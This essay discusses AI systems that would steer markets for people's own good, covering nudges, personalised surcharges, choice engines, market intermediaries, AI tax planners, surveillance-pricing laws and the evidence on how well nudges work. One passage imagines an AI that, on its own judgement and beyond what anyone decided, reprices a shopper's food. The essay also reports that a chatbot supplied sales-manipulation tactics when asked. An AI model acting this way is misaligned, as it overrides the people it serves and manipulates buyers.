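# AI Steering of Markets for People's Good and the Legitimacy of Imposed Values

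## What it means to steer a market for people's good

Governments, employers and shops have long arranged prices and options to change how people buy, eat or save. Examples include taxes on sugary drinks and pension plans that enrol new staff unless they object. An AI could do the same across many markets at once. Such a steering system would adjust prices, defaults, rankings or payments to move people toward an end. When that end is the good of the people being steered, the system raises an old dispute in political philosophy over whether anyone may use power to promote one view of how other people should live.

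A hypothetical shopper opens a grocery app at 10:30 p.m. to order a frozen pizza, as she often does at that hour. An AI that has learned from her past orders and complaints predicts that she will regret it in the morning, so the app charges her $6.30 instead of the $6.00 her neighbour pays for the same pizza. A bag of lentils, which she tends to be glad of later, appears first on the screen and costs her $1.80 instead of $2.00. She can still buy the pizza, and on many evenings she does.

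Sellers already hold much of the data this would require. Broderick reported in *FTC warns retailers about AI-powered personalized pricing* (2026) that location, browsing history and purchase history can all help determine the price a person sees online. The app in the example has a different aim, which is to spare the shopper a regret.

### The basic terms

Choice architecture is the arrangement and presentation of options, including their order, their wording and the default, which is what a person gets by doing nothing. In *The Storrs Lectures*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013) says people encounter it whenever they enter a cafeteria, pick a mortgage or turn on a computer. A nudge is a change in choice architecture, such as moving the lentils to the top of the screen, that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or changing prices much.

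A corrective price is a tax, subsidy or price adjustment meant to offset a harm that buyers do not take into account. If the harm falls on other people, economists call it an externality. *Sin Taxes* (Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky, 2023) gives the example of sugary drinks, where the drinker does not pay all the resulting health care costs. If buyers harm their own future selves through error or weak self-control, the harm is called an internality.

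Allcott and colleagues stress that the size of an internality is the amount by which buyers underestimate the harm, which may be much less than the harm itself. Suppose the pizza causes the shopper a dollar's worth of bad sleep, and she already takes 70 cents of it into account when she orders. Her internality is 30 cents, and the surcharge corrects it exactly. If she takes the whole dollar into account and orders anyway because she likes pizza, she has no internality to correct.

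Paternalism is influencing people for their own good without their having asked for it. Whether a charge is paternalistic therefore depends on its motive. If the app added 30 cents because late deliveries wake the neighbours, it would be pricing an externality, and Sunstein does not count preventing harm to others as paternalism. The same charge would be paternalistic if it were meant to protect the shopper's sleep. On Sunstein's definition, even a five-cent charge is paternalistic if its purpose is to protect people against their own bad choices. Real policies often mix the two motives. Fuel-economy rules, for example, cut air pollution, but most of their benefit is the money drivers save on fuel.

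Sunstein also separates paternalism about means from paternalism about ends. A satnav corrects the route but leaves the destination to the driver, whereas an official who steers people toward a long life when they would rather run some risks is overriding their ends. He concedes that the distinction fails when the problem is self-control, as it is for the shopper. At half past ten she wants pizza, and at seven the next morning she wishes she had not ordered it. The surcharge is paternalism about means if her end is a life that goes well, but about ends if her end is pizza now. He suggests setting that question aside and looking at her total welfare over time, but whoever does this still faces the difficulty of adding it up.

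### Libertarian paternalism

In 2003 Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler published two papers defending libertarian paternalism, their name for the view that institutions may steer people toward what those people would themselves judge better, as long as those people stay free to opt out. They begin the shorter paper, *Libertarian Paternalism*, by attacking the assumption that people choose in their own best interest, which they call testable and false. Their evidence includes a study in which employees compared the likely retirement income from three unlabelled portfolios: their own, one that mimicked their colleagues' average choices, and one that mimicked the median. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

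The doctrine makes three claims: the steering serves people as they judge themselves, some steering is inevitable, and everyone may opt out.

In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted "better off" to be measured "as objectively as possible", and they had in mind choices that people would change if they had full information, unlimited powers of reasoning and no lack of willpower. The phrase "as judged by themselves" came later, in their 2008 book *Nudge*, where, as the economist Robert Sugden notes, they take care to say that the policy maker's judgement is not the test. Sunstein took the phrase up again in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* (2017), a comment on how to evaluate nudges. The two wordings can lead to different conclusions, because an objective measure leaves room to overrule a shopper who knows everything about late pizza and still prefers it.

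The claim that steering is inevitable rests on cases such as a cafeteria, which has to put some dish first, or a pension plan, which needs a rule for staff who never return the form. These choices can have large effects. Thaler and Sunstein cite a study in which initial enrolment in a savings plan rose from 49% to 86% once membership became the default.

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) hold that people should generally be free to opt out of any arrangement a planner sets up, and that the most cautious forms of libertarian paternalism make opting out almost effortless. They do allow some inconvenience. For example, a cafeteria may move its desserts to another spot, so that diners have to get up again to fetch one, as long as the desserts are not hard to find.

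Thaler and Sunstein use "paternalism" more broadly than the definition given earlier, which covers only help that people have not asked for. They count Save More Tomorrow, a plan that employees sign up for and that raises their pension contributions with each pay rise, as a success for their doctrine. At the first company to use it, those who joined went from saving 3.5% of pay to 11.6% in a little over two years. The narrower definition excludes this plan because people join it on purpose, a difference that will matter for AI agents that shoppers hire.

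Both papers apply the doctrine to private firms as well as governments. In a footnote to the longer one, Sunstein and Thaler say that evidence alone is unlikely to settle questions such as whether people are better off marrying young, and that they don't intend to take sides in reasonable disputes about what welfare is. It is easier for a pensions office to stay neutral in this way than for a system that prices food, credit and entertainment together.

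### Nudges and prices

The doctrine's standard examples are nudges, but a steering system would work largely through prices, which do not fit neatly into that category. The 2008 definition of a nudge covers changes that alter behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". It also requires, in a passage that appears in *Putting nudges in perspective*, that a nudge be "easy and cheap to avoid". Sunstein (2018), in *Misconceptions about nudges*, says plainly that taxes and subsidies are not nudges.

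A "nudge built into prices" is a nudge in the full sense only if the app changes how it shows a price, say by giving the cost per portion or using larger type, and leaves the total the same. If the total changes, the app has imposed a tax, though perhaps a very small one.

The word "significantly" seems to allow very small taxes, but it doesn't specify how small they must be. At least 116 countries tax sugary drinks, according to the World Health Organization (WHO), whose release *Cheaper drinks will see a rise in noncommunicable diseases and injuries* (2026) puts the median tax at about 2% of the price of a common soda. The shopper's surcharge is 5%. Judged by size alone, about half of those sugar taxes are closer to being nudges than her surcharge is, yet none of them is a nudge on Sunstein's definition. Sunstein also cites evidence that a charge as small as five cents on a grocery bag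 can change behaviour a good deal, partly because people mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain.

The size of a charge and its visibility can be adjusted separately. In the model of sports betting in *Shrouded Sin Taxes* (2024), a tax that buyers don't notice corrects nothing, and one that they half notice must be higher to have the same effect as one they fully notice. A shopper who notices only half of a 60-cent surcharge behaves as though it were 30 cents. To get the effect of a fully noticed 30-cent charge, a planner must therefore charge her 60 cents or make a smaller charge more visible. An AI that controls both the amount and how it is displayed can do either or combine the two.

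The label matters because much of the defence of nudges rests on how easy they are to ignore. A shopper can scroll past the lentils in a second, but if she disregards the surcharge she has to pay it, and ten such surcharges a day on things she buys would add up to about $1,100 a year. The reordered list seems best described as a nudge and the surcharge as a small corrective price, so an argument that justifies one may not justify the other.

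### What an AI adds

A sugar tax charges every buyer the same rate. In the framework of Allcott and colleagues, the best tax equals the average harm to others plus the average mistake at the margin, if the planner gives everyone's gains equal weight. Such a tax overcharges people who make no mistake and undercharges those who err most. A steering system could adjust the charge for each person, so that a shopper who sleeps badly after pizza pays 30 cents extra and her neighbour, who sleeps well after it, pays nothing extra. The system would need detailed information about both of them.

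The app could also revise its prices constantly. Legislatures are slow, and WHO found that few countries even adjust their drink and alcohol taxes for inflation. The app could drop the surcharge on a night when the shopper has worked late, or test a 20-cent surcharge against a 30-cent one and keep whichever leads to fewer regrets. But the shopper would never face a settled rule. Staff can read about a pension default, ask who chose it and complain, which is harder to do with a price that changes every evening.

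Existing measures also cover a narrow range of choices. Sugar taxes often leave out pure fruit juice, sweetened milk drinks and bottled coffee, and a pension default affects one decision at one employer. A steering system could act on food, credit, travel and entertainment together, and could detect that a shopper it had steered away from pizza was now ordering ice cream.

The single objective behind this steering may matter most. Sugar taxes, pension defaults and fuel labels come from different bodies with different aims, and no one has to decide how much health is worth in savings or pleasure. A system that steers all these markets toward one end has to weigh these goods against each other, whether or not anyone wrote the weights down.

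Sunstein notices a small version of the problem in car labels. A government that requires labels to show fuel economy, but not acceleration or style, influences what buyers care about as well as informing them. In what he calls a little science fiction, he imagines a government with direct access to all of a person's concerns. It could give her accurate information about every one of them, and would then be dealing only with the means to her ends. A well-informed AI might come closer to that than any ministry. But an AI that steers a market through prices does more than inform. To make it more expensive for her to pursue one concern and cheaper to pursue another, it needs a view of how those concerns rank.

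### Who does the steering

Four kinds of operator could add the 30 cents, and the shopper stands in a different relation to each.

If a state runs the system, the surcharge is a tax, and in a democracy she can vote against the people responsible for it. Sunstein and Thaler grant that governments are less constrained by market pressure than a cafeteria is, and that there is a real risk of officials making mistakes or overreaching.

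Competition does not always favour the buyer. Sunstein observes that firms that choose not to exploit their customers' errors can lose out to firms that do. A grocer who raises the price of pizza for the shopper's own good also collects the extra 30 cents, which gives the shopper some reason to doubt the motive. In the US, Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut recently restricted the use of shoppers' personal data to decide what they pay, as the Associated Press reported in *Consumer apprehension rises as US retailers adopt AI pricing tools* (2026). New Jersey's law on groceries prohibits prices based on personal data, whether the seller collects it online or through sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring in the store, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). Such a ban applies whatever the seller's motive, so unless it exempts personalised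 surcharges meant to help the shopper, it would seem to prohibit them too.

The shopper might instead tell her own AI agent to charge her extra for late-night pizza and put the extra money into her savings. This is not paternalism, because she asked for the help. The main worry is then whether the agent follows her instructions. Two proposed designs could work this way, though a state or a seller could also run them. Choice engines learn about a chooser and recommend or preselect options. Market intermediaries are AI agents that contract on behalf of many buyers and pay sellers according to the benefit they deliver.

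Finally, an AI might act on its own judgement. Suppose the grocer tells it only to keep customers satisfied in the long run, and it concludes that raising the price of pizza and lowering the price of lentils will do that. No voter, grocer or customer decided that this woman should eat less pizza, though whoever built and installed the system may well be answerable for the results.

Any of the four might do her good, but that doesn't settle whether they have the right to try. Judging what is good for her draws on a conception of the good, a view of what makes a life go well and how its parts rank, such as whether health matters more than pleasure, or tomorrow's energy more than tonight's company. A thirty-cent difference on one pizza hardly commits anyone to such a view. But the same ranking, applied to everything she and her neighbours buy, could favour one way of living over others even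 while every option stays on sale. The question is when such steering stops being ordinary policy and imposes one conception of the good life, and what could give any of these operators legitimacy. Legitimacy here means the right to exercise such power over people, which is different from exercising it well.

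## AI systems proposed for steering buyers and sellers

No one appears to run a system like the grocery app on a large scale, controlling many markets for the buyer's good. Parts of such a system exist as proposals, simulations, laboratory games, and commercial software that serves the seller. They differ in who would operate them and in which part of the design depends on a view of what is good for people.

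### Choice engines

Sunstein has extended the nudge tradition to AI with what he calls choice engines. He introduced them in a short paper, *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), and developed them in *Brave New World?*, drafted in 2024 and published in 2025. He starts from the fact that people differ. Home energy reports save households money on average, yet some households would pay not to receive them. A system that knew something about each household could send reports only to those that want them and would benefit.

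Someone shopping for a laptop might give a choice engine a budget of $1,200, a weight under three pounds and a battery life of eight hours, and the engine would narrow the options. A table of what similar customers prefer could do this without AI. But Sunstein thinks a large language model can also work as a choice engine, based on a few prompts he gave ChatGPT in 2024. He called its advice on large dogs excellent, partly because it almost matched his own tastes. This is a limited test, because the system is meant to help people whose tastes sometimes mislead them.

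His main example is buying a car. A study he cites, by Gillingham and colleagues, found that buyers treat a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. An engine could ask a buyer about her habits, work out what each car would cost to run, and show her three cars marked Good, Better and Best. Or it could show one marked "Best For You" and keep the rest a click away.

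How strongly the engine steers people is a separate choice, which Sunstein illustrates with retirement plans. An engine that only lists suitable plans is not paternalistic. He doesn't define a mildly paternalistic engine, though one that recommends a plan or sets an easily changed default would seem to fit. A moderately paternalistic engine makes the plans it rates badly harder to choose, for example by adding extra information, an "are you sure" query or several more clicks. A highly paternalistic one forbids every plan except the one it rates best for the employee, or makes the others exceedingly hard to get. Highly paternalistic engines fall outside libertarian paternalism, but Sunstein does not rule them out. He presumes that people should be free to choose, but thinks large internalities could override that presumption, and he finds the case for fuel-economy mandates on those grounds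 at least plausible.

Sunstein is less definite about who would run the engines. Many American employers already do something similar when they enrol staff in a plan chosen for them, and private sellers could offer their own engines. His abstracts describe engines "authorized or required by law", a phrase he keeps in *Liberal AI* (2026), where he draws on Mill and Hayek to defend freedom of choice. A law that authorised engines might set standards for any car dealer who wanted one, while a law that required them could oblige every dealer to show every buyer an approved ranking. *Brave New Nudge*, the Cosmos Institute's critical reply to *Liberal AI*, argues that the engine's greatest danger is that it works, whereas most critics of AI worry that it will fail.

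The engine's values are easy to overlook because so many of them are built into its ranking of cars. Any ranking has to treat a buyer's choice of a less efficient car as either a mistake or a preference. The research Sunstein reviews supports both interpretations. Buyers respond to petrol prices, and giving them better information about fuel economy did not change which cars they bought, which suggests that they already knew what they wanted. Yet many buyers turn down hybrids that would save them money, for no reason that researchers can identify.

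The AI must also weigh the buyer's future against her present. Sunstein again adds up her welfare over time, though he grants that someone might regard next year's self as a different person. He also imagines a "Keep It Simple" engine and a "Tell Me Everything" engine, where the AI assigns each customer to the one she would choose if she were informed and free of bias. Even the amount of information she sees would then depend on a guess about what she would want without errors or lapses of self-control.

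Harms to other people complicate the ranking further. Sunstein supposes that a ton of carbon does $100 of damage. If one car emits 15 tons more than its rival over its lifetime, the engine would add $1,500 to its cost, and a buyer who would have been $1,000 better off with that car would see it ranked second. The engine might count carbon by default, count it only on request, or show both rankings. In the abstract of the published version, Sunstein (2025) says that engines might "nudge or require" consumers to take such harms into account. Showing both rankings seems the best option by far, because the label "Best For You" would be false for a car that ranked first because of its benefits to other people. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT to allow for the social cost of carbon, it ranked the Tesla Model 3 first but gave no figure for emissions or their cost, so a buyer could not have told how much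 they affected the ranking.

Sunstein warns that engines might be crude or biased, and that the people who design them might want the customer's money. He asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car and got ten tactics, one of which was to place a slightly more expensive and less attractive model beside the one being sold. His remedies come from consumer protection, such as limits on hidden fees and on options that are plainly worse than others on offer. Such rules would prevent much exploitation, but they don't specify how much weight an honest engine should give fuel savings relative to acceleration.

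### Market intermediaries

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit research group, wants to change what sellers are paid for, whereas a choice engine changes what the buyer sees. Its proposal, *Market Intermediaries* (2025), argues that sellers charge for whatever is easy to measure, such as hours worked or subscriptions sold, even when buyers care about something else. A single buyer can't negotiate better terms, and giving her a personal AI agent would not help much, because Google has no reason to manage a billion different contracts worth $20 each. An intermediary representing many buyers could ask for contracts that pay sellers by results.

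Contracts like this already exist in a few industries. Airlines pay some maintenance firms according to whether the aircraft can fly on schedule, and some health insurers pay providers according to their patients' health. The institute thinks such contracts are rare elsewhere because most outcomes are hard to measure and expensive to check. It thinks an AI that can interview thousands of people cheaply would remove much of this obstacle.

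The proposal explains the design through car repair, where customers often cannot judge the work. It has five components:

- The assessor learns what each customer wants, such as a car that lasts rather than one that looks good, and then uses interviews or performance data to check whether the shop delivered it. It has to notice benefits that nobody listed, such as a mechanic who teaches the customer something, and catch shops that bribe customers for good reports.
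- The bundler groups customers who have the same model or need similar repairs, and finds shops that specialise in them.
- The contract builder ties the price to an outcome. Each shop offers a floor and a ceiling, and may bid differently for a car that runs well for six months and one that runs well for two years.
- The central mechanism allocates the bundles of customers to shops, using their bids, the confidence those bids signal and their past performance.
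- Working capital financing tides the shop over until the outcome is known and the payment arrives.

The floor and ceiling in a shop's bid reveal something about the quality of its repairs that the shop knows and customers don't. Suppose one shop bids $300 and $700 for a repair and another bids $450 and $550, and the intermediary pays the ceiling if the car runs well for two years and the floor if it doesn't. If a shop's repairs last with probability p, the wide bid earns it 300 + 400p dollars on average and the narrow bid 450 + 100p. The wide bid therefore earns more only if the shop's repairs last more than half the time. The bids are an imperfect signal because a small shop with excellent mechanics may still bid narrowly if it can't afford a run of bad luck. Outcomes also depend on the customer. One reader who commented on the proposal gave the example of gym members, who get healthier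 only if they turn up and train.

According to the institute, sellers would earn money for "goodness" as the buyers define it. If that holds, the arrangement is no more paternalistic than an agent that a shopper instructs herself. But what sellers receive depends on how the assessor interprets what buyers say. In a later outline of the project, *LLM Market Intermediaries*, the AI looks past "surface-level preferences" to people's deeper values, on the ground that advertising and addiction distort what they buy. Under the original proposal, the system would eventually infer much of this information instead of asking for it. The intermediary might then pay the grocer for something else even if a customer says she simply likes late-night pizza. One of the suggested applications does not use the buyers' definition at all. It would organise the market for the chips that run AI around "a basket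 of pro-social causes", which somebody would have to choose.

A footnote lists the safeguards. Intermediaries would be audited non-profits, several would compete in each market, their assessments would be open to inspection, and their only purpose would be to measure outcomes and route payments. Competition seems the weakest safeguard, because it protects only buyers who can tell which intermediary most accurately measures what is good for them, and the scheme exists because buyers find this hard to judge. The non-profit rule may not be firm either. Oliver Klingefjord, who wrote the proposal with Joe Edelman, told a funder on the page for *AI-driven market alternatives for a post-AGI world* that the institute was also planning a for-profit spin-out, which it hoped to structure so that perverse incentives would not dominate it.

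The institute planned a pilot on social life with 200 people. An AI would interview them about what was missing from their friendships and spend money on outings and events for them. The funding request was for $185,000, including $20,000, or $100 a person, for the AI to allocate. Organisers would receive the money only if participants reported a meaningful and positive experience. A control group would shop in the ordinary way.

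The pilot would have been a weak test of the idea. According to the outline, participants would spend gifted money while the control group spent its own, and people may well enjoy an evening more when someone else pays. The pilot would also be judged on much the same kind of reports as those that released the organisers' money. The institute itself warned funders that 200 participants would not include the cheats and arbitrageurs a real market attracts.

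It is unclear whether the full trial ever ran. The June 2025 proposal scheduled it for that summer, and the undated outline for "this autumn". In August the institute was looking for testers for a social app that suggests small activities for two friends to do together, and said it would add contracts once this worked well. The institute wrote on the funding page that the money had arrived, the work was well under way and early results would come soon, but it had posted none there by June 2026. No results are announced in the titles on a list of the institute's posts from that spring either. The case for market intermediaries therefore rests on the argument and on the older contracts for aircraft and health care, where the outcome is far easier to define than a good friendship.

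### AI that sets taxes and transfers

Researchers have more results for AI that redistributes money across a whole population, though the populations are small or artificial. Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built the best-known early example, *The AI Economist* (2020). In their simulation, AI workers earn income by gathering wood and stone, trading them and building houses. An AI planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket and divides the revenue equally among the workers. The workers and the planner learn together by trial and error, so the workers adapt to the taxes while the planner is still adjusting them. Some workers learn to alternate high and low incomes to reduce what they owe.

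The planner's goal was to maximise equality multiplied by output. If equality runs from 0 to 1, an economy that produces 1,000 coins with an equality of 0.5 scores 500, and one that produces 800 coins with an equality of 0.65 scores 520. The planner would choose the second economy, even though it produces a fifth less. On this measure, the planner did 16% better than a leading formula from tax theory by the economist Emmanuel Saez. But the researchers chose the measure, and the planner would have learned different taxes if they had given equality half as much weight.

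In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues at DeepMind used AI to find a rule for dividing money that people would vote for. Four players received unequal sums and decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew before the rule divided it among them. The researchers trained the AI on simulated players, and a majority of real players preferred its rule to several standard ones, including equal shares. The AI's rule rewarded players for the proportion of their money they contributed, which helped those who started with less, and returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of it. Voting gives such a rule more legitimacy than a formula chosen by researchers would have. However, money was the only good at stake in the game, and players who voted for another rule still had to live under the winner.

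Koster and colleagues later applied the same approach to a harder problem, in a game they published in 2025. An AI planner handed out resources from a shared pool to people who could either return them with interest or keep them. Its goal was the largest total return. It learned to vary how much it gave according to the size of the pool and to give less, for a while, to people who kept everything. The researchers then studied its behaviour and wrote a similar rule that they could explain to players, who preferred it to the AI planner.

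Language models have also made the simulated populations more detailed. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten and colleagues had models play up to 100 workers, with incomes and backgrounds based on US census data, while another model proposed tax schedules. The planner's schedules again produced higher welfare for the simulated workers than Saez's formula did. Real taxpayers may not behave like language models, so this is better evidence about the method than about any particular tax.

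These planners redistribute money or sustain a common pool, and they let people spend what they receive as they choose, so none of them is paternalistic in the sense used here. They are relevant because a planner of this kind can learn how people respond to a charge and adjust it toward almost any target, which could be sleep or savings as easily as equality.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks how people would get an income once AI does nearly all economically useful work. One possibility he raises is an economy of AI systems that gives people resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", based on a judgement ultimately derived from human values. He also mentions a universal basic income, and says all such solutions have many possible problems.

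Amodei makes this suggestion only in passing, so it should not be treated as a design, but it goes further than anything else in this section. A surcharge on pizza affects one purchase, whereas here a person's income would depend on what the AI systems rewarded. If they paid more for teaching children than for playing video games, many people would teach, even though nobody had forbidden the games. Amodei does not say whose values would count or who could change the rewards. Appealing to human values does not settle most of this, because people disagree about how much teaching and games are worth.

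### Personalised pricing as sellers practise it

Sellers already have much of the technology needed to steer buyers. In *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026), Smalley reports a whistleblower's claim that a large ride-hailing firm charged customers more when their phone batteries were low, since they might have no other way home. A San Francisco news outlet found that the same New York hotel rooms cost more when its reporter's browser appeared to be in San Francisco than in Phoenix. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit over prices that depended on whether a customer was inside the store or in its car park.

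How common this is remains uncertain. Smalley notes that public evidence is limited, and Kim (2026) reports in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* that many of the companies under scrutiny deny the practice. On 28 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into personalised prices and pay, with orders to nine companies. Smalley reports that they include Delta, Uber, Instacart and Walmart.

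All the known or alleged examples serve the seller. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the FTC describes personalised pricing as using personal data to set a price at what the company believes the individual is willing to spend. A system designed for the buyer's good could use the same software to change the price, but it would have to predict what she will later regret. That is harder than predicting what she will pay, and the seller gets no immediate feedback on it.

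American lawmakers have responded mainly with disclosure rules and, more recently, with bans. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect on 10 November 2025, requires a business that sets prices with an individual's personal data to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" (Regulatory Oversight, 2025). The law's exceptions cover ride fares that use location only to calculate distance and time, many financial and insurance firms, and some discounts for existing subscribers (Proskauer, 2026).

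Enforcement is fairly lenient. Only the state attorney general can act, and she must first send a letter giving the business time to correct the problem. After that, the penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, according to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King (2026). According to LexBlog, the attorney general wrote to Instacart in January 2026 about reports that shoppers saw different prices for the same product at the same store, and suggested that Instacart's disclosures might not have been clear enough.

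The FTC proposed a similar national approach in August 2026. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* quotes the agency's concession that Congress has not given it the power to prohibit personalised pricing in all circumstances. Instead, the FTC would treat some undisclosed personalised prices as deceptive or unfair. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), where consumers reasonably expect a price not to depend on their data, the seller should disclose both that the price is personalised and the basis for personalising it. That would tell a shopper more than New York's notice, which would use the same wording for a pizza surcharge meant to protect her sleep and a fare that rose because her battery was dying.

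In June 2026 the New York State legislature passed a ban, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb. By mid-November the governor had not signed it. On 12 November the New York City Council passed its own ban by 44 to 5, a few weeks after Seattle adopted one. The city's bill allows fines of up to $1,000 per violation and exempts genuine, transparent discounts and rewards, including loyalty programmes.

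That exemption matters for benevolent steering as well as for profit. A grocer who could not add 30 cents to one shopper's pizza might raise the price to $6.30 for everyone and give her neighbour a 30-cent reward, so that both would pay the same as they would have with the surcharge. It is uncertain whether the city would accept this as a genuine discount. If it did, a seller trying to charge each customer the most they would pay could use the same method.

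## How much nudges, prices and AI persuasion change what people do

How worrying these designs are depends partly on how strongly people respond to them. The grocery app's reordered screen and 30-cent surcharge are a nuisance at worst if they hardly change what the shopper buys, but they give whoever runs the app real power over how she eats if they change it a lot. Researchers have run hundreds of trials of nudges, but estimates of the average effect differ by a factor of ten or more.

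### The dispute over the average

The high estimate, an average effect of d = 0.43, comes from *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 447 effects from 212 publications. Cohen's d is the difference between the nudged and control groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people vary. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.43 puts about 67% of nudged people above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the nudge had no effect.

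Later that year the same journal printed two replies that used the same data and corrected for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than disappointing ones. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, put the average effect at 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three methods and got -0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

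One way to correct for publication bias is to estimate how many results are missing. Suppose journals have published 20 trials with statistically significant results, averaging a 10-point effect, and 5 trials without, averaging 1 point. The plain average is 8.2 points. If every significant trial is published but each of the others has only a one-in-ten chance, those 5 trials represent 50, and the average falls to about 3.6 points.

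Another kind of correction uses the size of the trials. A small trial has to find a large effect to reach significance, so if journals favour significant results, the small trials in print will show bigger effects than the large ones. Statisticians draw a line through the results and extend it to estimate what a trial with no sampling error would find. This method can mislead because small trials sometimes do have bigger effects, for example because someone talked to each participant in person.

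Maier and colleagues averaged many models of both kinds, giving the most weight to those that best predicted the data. They found that the evidence favours neither a zero nor a nonzero overall average. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.11. They found no effect for nudges that provide information and almost none for reminders and similar help. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, had a larger estimated effect of 0.12 or 0.23, depending on the method, though with wide uncertainty.

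The newer *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) also corrects for researchers adjusting their analysis until a result becomes significant. Many published nudge results sit just past the threshold for significance, which suggests some researchers did this. The corrected average is 0.17, but the margin of error runs from about -0.08 to 0.43, so it rules out neither zero nor the original estimate.

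Corrections don't always work either. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes a comparison by Kvarven and colleagues of averages from the published literature with large, preregistered replications on 15 psychology topics. The published averages were nearly three times as large as the replication results, and three standard corrections did little to close the gap.

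The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack raised a different objection in *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a September 2026 post on his blog Replication Index. About 91% of the published effects point in the intended direction. Most are small and a few are very large, so on a graph they resemble the right half of a bell curve centred near zero. The models behind the estimates of 0.04 and -0.01 assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve, which implies that many other nudges backfired and were never published. Schimmack points out that the same data would appear if nudges rarely backfire, usually do little and occasionally do a lot. The published results cannot show which is true, so the near-zero average depends on the assumption of symmetry.

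This seems right, and it also applies to Cai and colleagues, because they too assume a bell curve. Schimmack's alternative figures are less convincing. He calculates that the truly positive effects in the two teams' models average 0.26 and 0.44. But the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average. If the standard deviation is 0.5, as in one of the models, that average is about 0.40 even when nudges backfire as often as they succeed. A planner can't know in advance whether a new nudge will succeed or backfire.

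### What two government nudge units found

A complete record of trials, including failures, makes these assumptions unnecessary. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained such a record from two large American nudge units, which test behavioural ideas for federal agencies and city governments. They analysed 126 randomised trials covering more than 23 million people. The units had never written up most of their trials as academic papers.

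In a comparison group of 26 trials from academic journals, the average nudge raised the share of people doing the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points. The average increase in the nudge units' trials was 1.4 points, from a base of 17.2%, or about 14 more people for every thousand who got a redesigned letter or email.

Most of the gap seems to come from publication bias acting on small trials. The typical academic trial had 484 people in each group and could reliably detect only effects above 6.3 points, while the typical unit trial had about 10,000 and could detect effects above 0.8 points. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academics write up and publish a trial without significant results only about a tenth of the time. Adjusting for this lowers the journal average to 3.2 points. The largest journal trials found effects of around one point, similar to those in the unit trials.

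Academics also more often approached people face to face or changed how a choice was presented, while the units mostly sent simplified letters and emails. Without adjusting for trial size, these differences can account for up to two thirds of the gap, so the explanations based on nudge type and trial size overlap. Having academics on the team made no difference.

The figure of 8.7 was also too high because it included faulty studies. For *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), the three psychologists who write the blog Data Colada read the studies with the largest effects. In one, a person dressed as a Swedish supermarket employee told shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than other brands, and the organic share of sales apparently rose from 25% to 76%. The researchers had compared these sales with the previous week's instead of using a randomly assigned control group. DellaVigna and Linos rechecked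 their data, dropped the faulty studies and revised the journal average to 6.4 points, which is still more than four times what the units found.

The 1.4-point figure seems to be the best available estimate for a light nudge delivered by letter or email on a large scale. An employee of the Behavioural Insights Team, which ran one of the two units, makes this case in Behavioral Scientist's *Making Sense of the "Do Nudges Work?" Debate*, arguing that the effects are real and that publication bias cannot explain them. They also cost almost nothing to produce. But the units could seldom change defaults, and the people they contacted were not shopping. An app that controls the screen on which people buy has stronger tools than a letter.

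### Whether an average means anything

*Meaningless Means #1* (Data Colada, 2022) argues that both the original average and the corrected ones are meaningless because they combine studies that have little in common. In the least successful of the food studies that Mertens and colleagues pooled, people imagining a restaurant meal chose vegetarian dishes less often when the menu listed them in a separate section (d = -0.24). In the most successful, a cafeteria served 50% more pasta and customers ate more of it (d = 3.08). The average of the two is 1.42, which describes neither. The researcher who ran the pasta study told Data Colada that it had not involved a nudge.

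Maier and colleagues answered in a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles that an average can improve the estimate for a single study. A surprising result from one small trial is probably partly due to luck, so it makes sense to pull it toward the results of similar trials. In their example, the estimated effect of one reminder study is only 0.07 after this adjustment. This is a good reason to expect less from a striking small trial, but it doesn't help a planner choose between smaller plates and text messages.

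Broader reviews have the same problem. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and "boosts", which try to improve people's decision-making skills. The average effect was 0.17 before correction and 0.06 after, with a lot of unexplained variation. Another 2025 review pooled 14 meta-analyses of nudging, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people. According to Stehlík's summary in *Signal vs. Noise* (2025), the review's corrected average was indistinguishable from zero, and it found no reliable pattern in where nudges succeed. The review rated most of the 14 meta-analyses as low or critically low in quality, which may explain the lack of a pattern.

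Narrower reviews allow a fairer comparison, but their results are no more favorable to nudges. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covers 89 studies that tried to improve people's health by telling them how others behave. The small average effect disappeared after correction.

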